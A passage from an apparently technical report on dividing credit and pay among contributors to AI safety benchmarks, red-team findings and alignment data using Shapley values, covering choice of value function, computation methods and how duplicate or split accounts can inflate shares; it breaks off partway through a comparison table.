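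The simplest value function for a set of questions is their total information about some agreed group of models. Information adds up across questions, so each writer's Shapley value is the information in their own questions. This is convenient, but it gives the thousandth question of a kind as much credit as the first. Users of the benchmark care about the standard error of a model's estimated ability, which is one divided by the square root of the total information. If the existing questions carry 25 units, the error is 0.2. Another 25 units bring it down to 0.141, and 25 more to 0.115, so the second addition helps less than half as much as the first. A project that used the reduction in error as its value function would give less and less credit for more of the same.

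A small share of a benchmark's questions can be enough to rank models. Spagliardi and colleagues chose questions to suit each model and closely reproduced the full ranking with at least 80% fewer questions on every benchmark where that was possible. The reduction reached 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts. A project that paid writers only for how much their questions helped rank models could therefore pay most of them almost nothing.

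The information in a question also depends on which models it tests. With a = 1 and b = 3, a question gives 0.045 units about a model of ability 0 and 0.25 about a model of ability 3. The estimation method also matters. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares information computed from a single best estimate of each question's difficulty with information averaged over the uncertainty in that estimate. The two methods ranked the questions in loosely similar orders for a fairly weak model (a correlation of 0.28) and in partly opposite orders for a fairly strong one (−0.40).

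Measuring value by information also leaves out coverage, the range of dangers that a benchmark checks for. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every chatbot they tested gave the same answer. Most were items that all the models got right, and many of these concerned safety. Such items can't rank today's models, but a developer would want to know if the next model failed one. A project could add a fixed amount to v for each type of hazard that a coalition's questions test adequately.

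Questions also have to be correct, and hard ones often aren't. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions from the same benchmark. A wrong answer key makes a question look hard, so accepting only questions that models fail lets such errors through. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version of the benchmark.

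It seems best to give a question no value in any coalition until reviewers have confirmed that its answer is correct. If a question was unusable until someone repaired it, and the repairer could not have written it, its value depends on both people, so the Shapley value gives each of them half.

### Red-team findings

For red-teaming, a natural value function is the summed severity of the distinct flaws that a coalition found. A flaw counts once, however many members reported it. Let s_f be the severity of flaw f and k_f the number of testers who found it. Tester i's Shapley value is then

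φᵢ(v) = Σ s_f / k_f,

where the sum runs over the flaws that i found. In other words, the finders of each flaw split its severity equally.

We can prove this one flaw at a time. In any joining order, the first of flaw f's finders to arrive adds s_f, and everyone else adds nothing. Each of the k_f finders arrives before the others in 1/k_f of the orders, so each averages s_f / k_f, and testers who missed the flaw average zero. The full value function is the sum of these single-flaw functions, so by linearity each tester's share is the sum of their shares for the individual flaws.

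*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for publishers who report the same news, and *MaxShapley* (2025) gives a general theorem for contributors whose contributions overlap. The split also stays the same if the group scores a coalition by what would be lost without it, so that a flaw counts only when all its finders are in the coalition. This scoring rule is the dual of the original function, and *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) includes a proof that a function and its dual have identical Shapley values.

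Suppose Farah, Goran and Hana find three flaws. All three testers find the first, which has severity 9, so each gets 3. Farah and Goran find the second, with severity 6, and get 3 each. Hana alone finds the third, with severity 4, and gets all 4. Farah and Goran get a total of 6 each and Hana gets 7, although the flaws she found have a lower total severity (13) than the flaws each of them found (15).

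But equal splitting follows from the value function as much as from the Shapley value. Mobius and colleagues show that two quite different payment rules are also Shapley values. One counts an item only if the coalition includes whoever reported it first, and the other gives a coalition nothing unless it can supply every item. If Farah was the first to report both of the flaws she found, the three functions divide the 19 points like this:

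| What a coalition gets value for | Farah | Goran | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw that any member found | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Every flaw that a member reported first | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the complete set of three flaws | 3⅙ | 3⅙ | 12⅔ |

All three divisions satisfy all four axioms. Goran could get 6 points or nothing, and he can't appeal to the Shapley value to decide which. The group has to decide whether to reward speed and whether an incomplete list of flaws is useful.

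The choice of rule matters only if someone can see the overlaps. Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on AI answers to 1,974 search queries about a conflict between Iran and the United States. Across all the articles they had collected, the average cited item appeared in 22.4 publications. Established news outlets earned 42% of the money under equal splitting and 46% to 50% when only the first report counted. When the researchers looked only at the articles retrieved for each query, 86% of the items seemed to come from a single publisher, and the rules produced almost the same payments. Companies that keep private lists of flaws in their own models also see only some of the overlaps, so they will pay in full for findings that others already have.

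Someone also has to assign the severities. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) mentions a software flaw that scored 8.1 out of 10 on a bounty platform and 3.5 in a national database. A tester who found it alone would earn less than half as much under the lower score. A shared scoring guide probably helps a lot. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people used the same guide to rate threats to an AI payment system, and they matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Because bands are much coarser than scores, this agreement supports paying a fixed amount per band.

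### How far the choice can move the money

In all these cases, a reasonable person could have picked another function. Diehl and Wilson (2025) studied how much this choice matters when the contributors are data points, in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. They describe three families of functions. Within each family, all the functions are about equally defensible.

- Small coalitions: many training methods break down on very little data. Ordinary regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so the valuer must either change the method for small coalitions or treat them as worthless. One popular software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.
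- Rescaled scores: mean squared error and its square root always agree about which of two models is better, but they give different marginal contributions.
- Costs of mistakes: a medical test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and people seldom agree exactly how much worse one is than the other.

Rescaling the measure of value can change how a reward is divided. Suppose a model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 10 without new data, 6 with source A, still 10 with source B, and 2 with both. If value is the reduction in this error, A's Shapley value is 6 and B's is 2, so they divide $60,000 into $45,000 and $15,000. If value is instead the reduction in mean squared error, which is 100, 36, 100 and 4 in the same four cases, the Shapley values are 80 and 16. The split becomes $50,000 and $10,000, so B's pay falls by a third even though the final model is the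 same.

Diehl and Wilson measured how favourable an outcome is to a person or group by their total value, their rank, and whether their data are kept when a developer discards the lowest-valued part of the dataset. They computed values for three classification and two regression datasets, varying one choice at a time. They treated coalitions smaller than a cutoff as worthless, with cutoffs of up to 10% of the data, switched between the two error measures, and tried 100 weightings in which a false alarm cancelled between 1 and 1.5 correct detections.

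Most individual payouts changed substantially. In a credit dataset, changing only the cut-off for small coalitions could shift the median person's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by up to fifteen times. Between 2% and 5% of data points could move into or out of the bottom 10%. The Banzhaf value puts little weight on very small coalitions, so its rankings were much steadier when the cut-off changed. It was about as unstable as the Shapley value when the other two choices changed.

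A biased valuer can exploit this with little computation. Given a short list of defensible functions, the valuer can compute everyone's payments under each and keep the one that is best for a favoured group. For the cut-off, the valuer only needs to estimate the average scores of coalitions of each size once, and can then try every cut-off by replacing the scores below it with the base model's score, without training anything new. The relative weight on false alarms is even easier to exploit, because a group's total value changes linearly with it, so one end of the allowed range is always best for the group. Every function the valuer might publish would look reasonable, which makes the favouritism very hard to prove.

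Even an honest valuer can get very different rankings depending on the performance measure. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued 100 training points from each of eight datasets using accuracy and then using F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases. The two Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset but −0.47 on a credit dataset, where points that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. The two Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than the Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, including the credit data, where their correlation was 0.87, and less closely on the other.

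These experiments mostly value single records in small datasets. A few large sources may be easier to value. Tamine and colleagues got broadly consistent results when they valued nine sources of preference data under three reward models. But size alone doesn't guarantee a reliable valuation, as Diehl and Wilson found that a valuer could also favour random groups containing a tenth of the data.

### Fixing the function in advance

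It is worth publishing a project's value function before anyone contributes, because this stops the valuer from trying many functions once the data are in. But an organiser who already knows roughly what people will supply can still choose a function that favours certain contributors. If the organiser's own staff will write the chemistry prompts, for example, the organiser can favour them by giving chemistry a high weight, even a year in advance. Diehl and Wilson warn that transparency alone may not be enough while the choice of function remains unconstrained.

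Publishing the function also lets contributors tailor their work to it. Mobius and colleagues note that the complete-set rule rewards publishers for being "hard to cluster", so that nobody matches their reports with anyone else's. Red-teamers could do the same by describing a common jailbreak in unusual terms.

The other reply is to test several functions. Tamine and colleagues measure roughly how far one can shift the balance between two criteria before a given number of pairs swap places in the ranking. This takes almost no extra computation once the values exist. Contributors have less reason to argue about the function if the ranking hardly changes. A large change reveals a disagreement that the test can't resolve. The test also covers only the alternatives that someone thought to include. Paying everyone their average over several functions is, by linearity, the same as using the average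 of the functions, so someone still has to choose the functions and their weights.

### Who chooses, and value that appears later

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) describes valuation methods as "governance devices" that can change who has bargaining power. This seems right, so whoever chooses the function should not gain from the choice. A funder who has put up a fixed sum and contributes nothing else is a good candidate, since they pay the same total however it is divided. Contributors should still have to agree to the function before they know how they would fare under it. Annotators and volunteers need a say as well as the organisations that sign the contracts, or the function will tend to favour whatever those organisations supply.

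Some safety work becomes valuable only later. A question that today's models nearly always fail may be very informative about next year's, and a flaw that is harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in a system that can spend money. A project can hold back part of its funds and reassess the work on a fixed date. Because the Shapley value is linear, the values for the first period and the later one add up to the Shapley value of the whole. If the flaw Hana found is worth 4 points now and another 10 in two years, she gets 4 and then 10, provided she is still the only person who found it and the money is still there.

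Other safety value can never be measured, because nobody observes the accident that a developer prevented by fixing a flaw. Leaving this value out of the value function treats it as worth nothing, while a guessed number looks like a measurement and changes everyone else's share of a fixed sum. As with searches that find nothing, a fee agreed beforehand is better, provided it comes from a separate budget. The fee is still a guess, but contributors can argue about it directly.

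## Computing contributions to alignment data

When the contributions are training data, computing the value function requires training a model for every non-empty coalition of sources, which is 2ⁿ − 1 models for n sources. Each source belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, so if training compute is proportional to the amount of data, the whole calculation takes as much compute as training on the full dataset 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.

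| Sources | Coalitions to train | Equivalent number of full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 |
| 9 | 511 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

A project with a small model could manage five sources this way. Nobody could manage twenty.

### Sampling the joining orders

Ghorbani and Zou avoid most of this training by sampling joining orders at random, a method called permutation sampling. They also have a rule for stopping early:

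1. Train on all the data and record the score. Rescore the same model on resampled versions of the test set to see how much the score varies by chance, and use that variation as a tolerance.
2. Put the sources in a random order.
3. Starting from the score with no data, add the sources one at a time, retrain after each, and credit each source with the change in score.
4. Once the score is within the tolerance of the full-data score, stop training and credit the remaining sources in that order with zero.
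5. Repeat with new random orders, and average each source's credits until the averages settle.

Step 4, called truncation, saves a lot of computation when the players are thousands of single records, because a record added late hardly changes the score. Ghorbani and Zou found that truncation introduced little bias. Truncation is riskier with a few large sources. If the last two sources in an order would raise the score by 5 points and then lower it by 5, truncation assigns zero to both.

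Sampling also brings luck into people's pay. Suppose someone estimated the split between Ana, Ben and Chen from 100 random orders instead of working through all six. Ben gets $60,000 in one of the six orders and nothing in the other five, so his estimated pay would have a standard error of about $2,200 around the correct $10,000. He could easily end up with $8,000 or $12,000. Using 10,000 random orders would reduce the error to about $220. The credits in each order add up to $60,000, so anything Ben gains by luck comes out of the others' shares.

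Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give a formula for the number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy. If r is the range of possible scores, then

(2r²n / ε²) · ln(2n / δ)

orders keep the overall error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For nine sources, an error of a tenth of the range and 95% confidence, this comes to about 10,600 orders and 95,000 scores, although only 511 coalitions exist. The formula allows for the worst case, and far fewer orders would usually do. Even so, each order of nine sources can require eight new models, so 64 orders may cost as much as training every coalition once. Sampling is really a method for large numbers of players.

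Jia and colleagues also proposed group testing, which scores random coalitions and uses each score to estimate the differences between many pairs of contributors at once. In theory, the number of scores needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of contributors instead of its square. But a coalition that contains both members of a pair, or neither, gives no information about the difference between them. With 1,000 contributors, about 87% of the sampled coalitions would give no information about any given pair, according to a formula in Wang and Jia (2023), *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*. Wang and Jia saw no significant advantage over permutation sampling in practice.

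### Values from a single training run

Ghorbani and Zou tried a version that needs less compute. For each ordering of the data, the model trains on each example once, one at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in score right after the model trains on it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents In-Run Data Shapley, which values every example during a single ordinary training run.

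A neural network trains in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase its error, or loss, on that example fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues treat each step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch. A coalition's value is how much the loss on some validation text would fall if the step used only those examples. Because the Shapley value is linear, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values for each step.

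A batch still has too many coalitions to try, so the method relies on an approximation. Each step is so small that the change in validation loss is nearly proportional to the change in the parameters. Under this approximation an example z adds the same amount to every coalition, and that amount is its Shapley value for the step:

φ_z ≈ η · (g_val · g_z),

where η is the step size, g_val and g_z are the gradients for the validation text and for z, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With η = 0.1 and g_val = (2, 1), an example with gradient (3, 0) gets 0.6 and one with gradient (−1, 1) gets −0.1. The second example moved the model in a direction that made it slightly worse on the validation text.

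This first-order version ignores overlap, so a hundred copies of a useful example in one batch would each earn full credit. A second-order version adds a term for the curvature of the loss, which lowers an example's value when similar examples share its batch. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, first-order estimates of the change in loss were generally within 10% of the true figure, and second-order estimates were generally within 4%.

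The calculation takes little compute because the product of two gradients in a layer of the network splits into two much smaller products, whose inputs ordinary training already computes. With enough memory, the first-order version takes about as long as ordinary training and the second-order version about twice as long. The GPT-2 run took about four days on one A100, a data-centre chip.

The results are useful for cleaning data. About 16% of the texts in a sample from the Pile, a large and already filtered training collection, had negative second-order values. After Wang and colleagues removed these texts, a new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The method also finds contributions that a search for copied wording would miss. When a validation text shared only a topic with a training text, the training text ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 by second-order value and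 about 20,900th by word matching.

In-Run values describe one particular model, while values based on retraining average over the models a training procedure could produce. Suppose two contributors supply equally useful data, but the shuffle puts more of one person's examples near the start, when the loss falls fastest. That person earns more from this run, although both would earn the same on average over many shuffles. This may be acceptable for sharing the income from a model already on sale, but the average is better for setting a price per record in advance.

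The method also uses unusual coalitions. At each step it measures how a subset would have changed a model that everyone's data had already shaped, not what the subset could have produced by itself. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages had positive value for the first few steps, then negative value, and finally almost none. If those pages taught the model the grammar it needed to learn from mathematics papers, they got no credit for that later benefit. In this respect the method resembles Zheng and colleagues' proposal to count only the order in which production actually happened.

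A project must also choose its validation data before training, or save copies of the model along the way and estimate the values afterwards. The fast calculation is designed for plain gradient descent and is only an approximation for Adam, an optimiser many developers use. Wang and colleagues tested the method on the first stage of training, where a model learns from ordinary text. In principle it could also work for preference data, but their experiments don't show how well.

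### Why the effects of preference sources add up

A different shortcut for preference data is to measure each source's effect on the model once, then add up the effects for any coalition. In the study that proposed reward-model scores and held-out accuracy as value functions, Tamine and colleagues show that this works under ideal conditions, because each source's effect is then fixed.

The result applies to direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on comparisons without first building a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, and Tamine and colleagues mainly used a relative of it, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives the complete response y to the prompt x. Training starts from a reference model π_ref and changes the log-probability of each response by

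f(x, y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

When people prefer response y⁺ to y⁻, the training loss depends only on f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻). DPO and IPO apply different formulas to this difference.

Now suppose a developer trains on the sources one after another, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

1. The loss for source i depends on f but not on the reference model separately. The best possible f for that source, fᵢ, is therefore the same whichever sources came before it.
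2. Training on source i adds fᵢ to the log-probabilities, along with a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. After all the sources in a coalition S, the log-probability of a response is its value in the base model π₀ plus the sum of the fᵢ plus a constant. The order of the sources makes no difference.
3. A model πᵢ trained on source i alone differs from the base model by the same fᵢ, again apart from a constant. So log πᵢ − log π₀ can stand in for fᵢ.

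Putting these together gives

log π_S(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + c_S(x),

where the sum runs over the sources in S. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out in any comparison between two responses.

Adding log-probabilities amounts to multiplying odds. Suppose the base model favours one response over another by 2 to 1. Training on source A alone raises this to 6 to 1, and training on source B alone lowers it to 1 to 1. A triples the odds and B halves them, so we can estimate the odds for a model trained on both, without training it, as 2 × 3 × ½ = 3 to 1.

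With nine sources, nine single-source models and the base model are therefore enough to score all 511 coalitions. The saving in computation is even larger than the reduction from 511 training runs to nine, because the nine runs together process each comparison about as often as one ordinary run on all the data, whereas training every coalition would process it 256 times as often.

The proof assumes that every source has a single best f, apart from the constants, and that training finds it. Real data don't meet this condition. A source that contains only mathematics prompts doesn't determine f for cooking prompts. And if people always prefer the same response in a pair, DPO has no finite optimum, because widening the gap between the two responses always reduces the loss.

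### Testing the shortcut

Tamine and colleagues therefore tested how well the formula predicts real models. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored responses to prompts, and divided it into nine sources by where the prompts came from. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They trained four chat models, SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, ranging from 135 million to about 4 billion parameters.

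For each model, they chose one coalition of three sources, one of six, and the full set of nine, and trained the model on each in three different orders. They then measured the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses on 512 held-out comparisons. To see how much these gaps vary with the random seed alone, they repeated the training three times in the same order with different seeds. The average change in the gaps was never more than twice this variation, whether they changed the order or used the formula instead of a model trained on the whole coalition. DPO gave similar results on the two smallest models.

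This is good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't yet show that the resulting payments are right. The test covered only three of the 502 coalitions with more than one member. A stronger test would compare the Shapley values with those computed by fully training a model on each coalition's data. With four sources, that would take only 15 training runs.

Developers also normally mix all their data together instead of training on one source after another. Even with exact optimisation, the two methods can give different results, because training on two identical sources in turn adds the same fᵢ twice, while mixing them has the same effect as using one. On SmolLM, the gaps under sequential and mixed training differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the ordinary retraining variation. The two kinds of model ranked the two responses differently in 1.3% of comparisons with three sources and 3.0% with nine.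 For this small model, sequential training was a reasonable substitute for mixing.

To value the nine sources, Tamine and colleagues had each base model generate 16 responses of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to each of the 512 prompts. For every coalition, they used the formula to identify the response to which the coalition's model would give the highest probability, and three reward models scored it. Scoring all 512 coalitions, including the empty one, let them calculate the Shapley values without sampling.

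Results for the sources were broadly consistent across the three reward models. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, most sources from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had values close to zero. ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, had values distinct from the rest under the UltraRM reward model. The makers of UltraFeedback also made UltraRM, so its scores for that dataset are not independent. Choosing any reward model is also a value judgement.

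The shortcut can score complete responses but can't write them. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and the correct probability of the next token depends on every way the response could continue. Multiplying the single-source models' probabilities token by token therefore generally gives the wrong probabilities. For each coalition, the shortcut could only select from responses that the base model had already written.

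This could be a serious problem for safety data. If none of the 16 responses to a dangerous request is a refusal, a source that teaches the model to refuse gets no credit on that prompt. A project could reduce the problem by adding responses from each model trained on a single source, since the formula works for any fixed list of responses.

### Many sources and uncertain samples

As more sources join, each one's value shrinks, and a small error in estimating that value can become larger than the value. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) work out how quickly this happens by keeping one dataset fixed and adding others drawn at random from a common population.

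Suppose the fixed dataset has mᵢ records and the others have m̄ on average. Adding it to a coalition of k others changes the overall mix by about mᵢ/(km̄). Let cᵢ measure how much the dataset's difference from the typical mix helps or harms the score. Its marginal contribution is then about cᵢmᵢ/(km̄), and averaging over coalition sizes gives

φᵢ ≈ (mᵢcᵢ / m̄) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / n.

For a dataset of average size with cᵢ = 1, this is 0.28 with 10 sources, 0.052 with 100 and 0.0075 with 1,000. An error of 0.01 would be acceptable with 10 sources, but with 1,000 it would exceed the value itself and make the estimate useless. To keep the error small relative to the value, Tamine and colleagues let the number of sampled orders grow faster than n²/(log n)², which rises about 44-fold between 100 and 1,000 sources. Permutation sampling did better than this worst case in their simulation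 with up to 3,500 sources, but the data were artificial. The theory also assumes that the score depends on the mix of the data, not the amount. A large source with a perfectly typical mix has cᵢ = 0, so the formula gives little guidance on what to pay it.

Another problem is that contributors may supply only a sample of their data. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) imagine hospitals that release 500 random patient records for each query. A different 500 would give a different Shapley value, so Jia and Pei estimate both a provider's average value and how much it varies from sample to sample. In a small worked example, three providers have estimated values of 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 with one set of samples and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 with another. The first provider ranks above the second with one set and below it with the other, although part of the difference comes from using only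 two joining orders each time.

In tests on wine-quality records and artificial data, increasing the number of draws from 10 to 200 reduced the variance of the estimated average by about 94% to 95%. When the providers could release only 2,500 wine records in total, resampling from one stored pool cut the variance to roughly a tenth or less of what four fresh draws gave. However, resampling can't correct an unrepresentative pool. These were small prediction tasks, and language models may behave differently.

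When setting pay, how much a contributor's computed value varies between samples or training runs matters as much as its average. If the difference between two contributors' values is smaller than that variation, the project has no good reason to pay them differently.

### When counting the data is good enough

The simplest alternative is to pay a fixed rate per comparison. Jia and colleagues give some theoretical support for this, showing that dividing the total equally among the records comes close to the Shapley value if replacing one record barely changes what the training method produces. This stability is hard to prove for neural networks. The formula for large numbers of sources leads to a similar conclusion, because two sources with the same cᵢ have values proportional to their sizes.

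Volume is probably a fair guide to contribution when the sources are similar, such as annotators who follow the same instructions on randomly assigned prompts, but it is a poor guide when they differ in kind. For example, payment per comparison would have paid the FLAN sources in proportion to their size, even though most of them added almost nothing under the three reward models.

There is little direct evidence on how well data volume measures contributions to language models. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* that counts of rows and tokens ranked sources less accurately than training a small stand-in model with and without each source. But the stand-in was a simple word-count classifier, the test was tiny, and the "correct" ranking came from the same stand-in.

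### What a project can afford

The sensible amount of computation depends on the number of sources and the amount of money to be divided. Suppose a project has $60,000 to divide and a full training run costs $500. With four sources, it can train all 15 coalitions for about $4,000. With nine, training every coalition would cost about $128,000, more than twice the money available. Training nine single-source models would cost about $500 in total, or about $1,500 if each is trained three times with different seeds. It would be wise to also train a few coalitions directly, to check the formula on the project's own data.

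The same method could handle twenty sources. Training would still take about as much compute as one full run, and a computer can work through the roughly one million coalitions with simple arithmetic. Beyond about thirty sources, the project would have to sample joining orders, but it would not need to train any more models.

None of these methods would work for paying thousands of individual annotators. The 3,603 people behind Community Alignment supplied about 65 comparisons each, and a model trained on 65 comparisons would reveal very little about the person who made them. The project could use In-Run values to look for bad data, which would take up to twice the compute of an ordinary training run, and single-source models to value larger groups of annotators. For individual pay, an hourly wage or a fixed rate per comparison is still better. Ghorbani and Zou themselves do not propose paying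 people exactly the Data Shapley value of their data.

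## Duplicates, split accounts and inflated shares

The calculations so far start from a fixed list of contributors. On an open platform, people add themselves to that list by opening accounts, so someone can sometimes earn more by opening extra accounts than by doing more work.

Suppose a fourth account joins the benchmark that Ana, Ben and Chen made, with prompts identical to Ben's. It may belong to an honest writer who had the same ideas, to someone who copied Ben's file, or to Ben himself. The value function is the same in all three cases, so the Shapley values are too: $45,000 for Ana and $5,000 for each of the three accounts with prompts. An honest newcomer has a fair claim to the $5,000, but a copier doesn't. If the account is Ben's, he still gets $10,000 in total, but Chen's share falls from $10,000 to $5,000. Ben could also split his prompts into two halves and register each under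 a different name, so that no prompt would appear twice.

### When a second account pays

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, give an example in which a seller gains by replication, or submitting the same thing more than once. Sellers A and B have identical data, and either copy produces the whole value, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A registers the same data again, there are three identical accounts with 1/3 each, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If the data earn $60,000, A has taken $10,000 from B without adding anything.

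Ben gains nothing from the same trick because his prompts are useless without Ana's protocol. In the sellers' case, whoever comes first in a joining order gets everything, and a second account raises A's chance of being first from 1/2 to 2/3. Ben gets paid only if Ana comes first and one of his accounts comes next. When Ana is first, his second account raises his chance of coming next from 1/2 to 2/3, but it lowers her chance of being first from 1/3 to 1/4, so his overall chance of being paid stays at 1/6. A third account would reduce his pay to $9,000.

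Han, Tople and colleagues (2020), in *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation with Applications in Machine Learning Marketplaces*, derive a general formula. Suppose a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. If contributor i registers twice, i's total Shapley value changes by

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] · (n − 1 − 2|S|) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the original number of contributors and the sum runs over the coalitions S without i. The middle factor is positive when S contains fewer than half of the other contributors, zero at exactly half, and negative above that. Seller A adds value only to the empty coalition, so A gains. Ben adds value only to the coalition containing Ana alone, which is exactly half of the others.

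Training data usually have diminishing returns: a dataset adds less to a large coalition than to a small one. Han and colleagues prove that, under this condition, registering the same data twice never lowers a contributor's total. More copies raise the total towards what the contributor could earn alone, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

The table shows what several tricks would do to the benchmark's $60,000, in thousands of dollars, with each person's accounts added together.

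| What happens | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone registers once | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben registers his prompts twice | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Ana registers her protocol twice | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Ana registers a copy of Ben's prompts under a false name | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana registers her protocol as two halves, both of them necessary | 50 | 5 | 5 |

Ana loses by duplicating her own protocol, because her two accounts compete with each other. But she gains $10,000 either by copying Ben's prompts or by splitting her protocol in two. A rule that only stopped people from duplicating their own work would not prevent the copying or the splitting.

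Copying by others also dilutes the original supplier's share. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the suppliers of the raw data kept half of the total value after one group of duplicates joined and a third after a second group joined. The researchers' order-aware rule gave the duplicates nothing, but it depends on a reliable record of who produced what first. A copier who registered before the original supplier would presumably collect the money.

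### Splitting without copying

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which a data provider divides its data among several accounts. Suppose 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of data are worth 0, 60, 84, 96 and 102, and two groups hold two units each. The group that joins first adds 84 and the other adds 18, so each has a Shapley value of 51, the average of the two.

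Now one group registers its two units as separate contributors. The other group adds 84 if it joins first, 96 − 60 = 36 if it joins second, and 102 − 84 = 18 if it joins last. These positions are equally likely, so its value falls to the average, 46. The two single units get 28 each, 56 in total. Nobody has copied anything, so a search for duplicates would not detect the split. If the other group also splits, both groups return to 51, but the project then has four contributors to value instead of two.

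Diminishing returns are not enough to make splitting pay. The four units add 60, 24, 12 and 6 in turn, so the drops between them are 36, 12 and 6. Lee and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from one population, splitting pays on average if the drops themselves keep shrinking. Let U(s) be the expected value of s units. The condition, which economists call prudence, is

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

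If the units added 40, 30, 20 and 10 instead, the drops would all be equal and splitting would change nothing. Models that learn quickly at first and then level off tend to fit the first pattern. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Ana's halved protocol shows that splitting can also raise a contributor's share when the parts depend on each other.

Lee and colleagues respond with a fifth axiom, faithfulness: a group's value must not depend on how anyone else's data are divided into groups. They restate the four Shapley axioms for groups and prove that only one rule satisfies all five, which is to give each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. The proof is short:

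1. Keep one group whole and divide all the others into single units. By faithfulness, this doesn't change the group's value.
2. Each single unit must have the same value as it would if everyone's data were divided into single units. There, the original four axioms require the ordinary Shapley value.
3. By efficiency, the group gets whatever remains of the total, which is the sum of its own members' Shapley values.

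In the example, each unit is worth 102/4 = 25.5, so each group gets 51 however many accounts it opens.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on an image generator trained further on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they divided the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10, the ordinary group values gave both brands substantially larger shares, while the shares under the faithful rule stayed stable. With the ordinary values, Google and Sprite received larger shares than Vodafone for images that the model made from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

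Grouping data in good faith can also distort shares. Lee and colleagues took health records from 442 people with diabetes and tried seven ways of grouping them by sex, age and body mass index. With ordinary group values, each of three age bands ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping, while the faithful rule always ranked the youngest band first.

The faithful rule takes a lot of computation because it needs the value of each record. Lee and colleagues estimate a group's sum directly, which is faster than estimating each record's value and adding them up, but they still allowed 20,000 evaluations of the value function in artificial games with 64 to 256 players. For language models, In-Run Data Shapley may take less computation, and a project could add up its values by contributor.

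Someone must also decide what counts as a unit. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that earlier valuation methods assume the units are fixed before valuation begins, so the protection that Lee and colleagues offer does not cover near-duplicates and synthetic variants. The faithful rule pays Ana $50,000 under any registration if the two halves of her protocol count as separate units, and $40,000 if the whole protocol is one unit.

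### What the remedies cost

The faithful rule doesn't stop copying either, because a copied record gets its own Shapley value. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first and call a general defence against both tricks an open problem.

Agarwal and colleagues propose penalizing similarity by multiplying each account's Shapley value by e^(−λx). Here x is the sum of the account's similarities to all other accounts, each between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, each of the two identical sellers starts with 1/(2e) of the total, or about 18%. If A registers twice, A's combined share falls to 2/(3e²), or about 9%. A no longer gains by copying, but B's share also falls, from 18% to 4.5%, although B has done nothing.

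Han and colleagues look for rules that resist replication without having to detect it. The Banzhaf value does, given diminishing returns: a first copy leaves the contributor's total unchanged, and further copies reduce it towards zero. They also propose a "robust Shapley value", which lowers the weight on each small coalition to the weight that the Shapley formula gives a middle-sized one. Here is what each rule pays the two sellers from $60,000, in thousands of dollars:

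| Rule | A and B, one account each | A, with two accounts | B | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 30 each | 40 | 20 | 0 |
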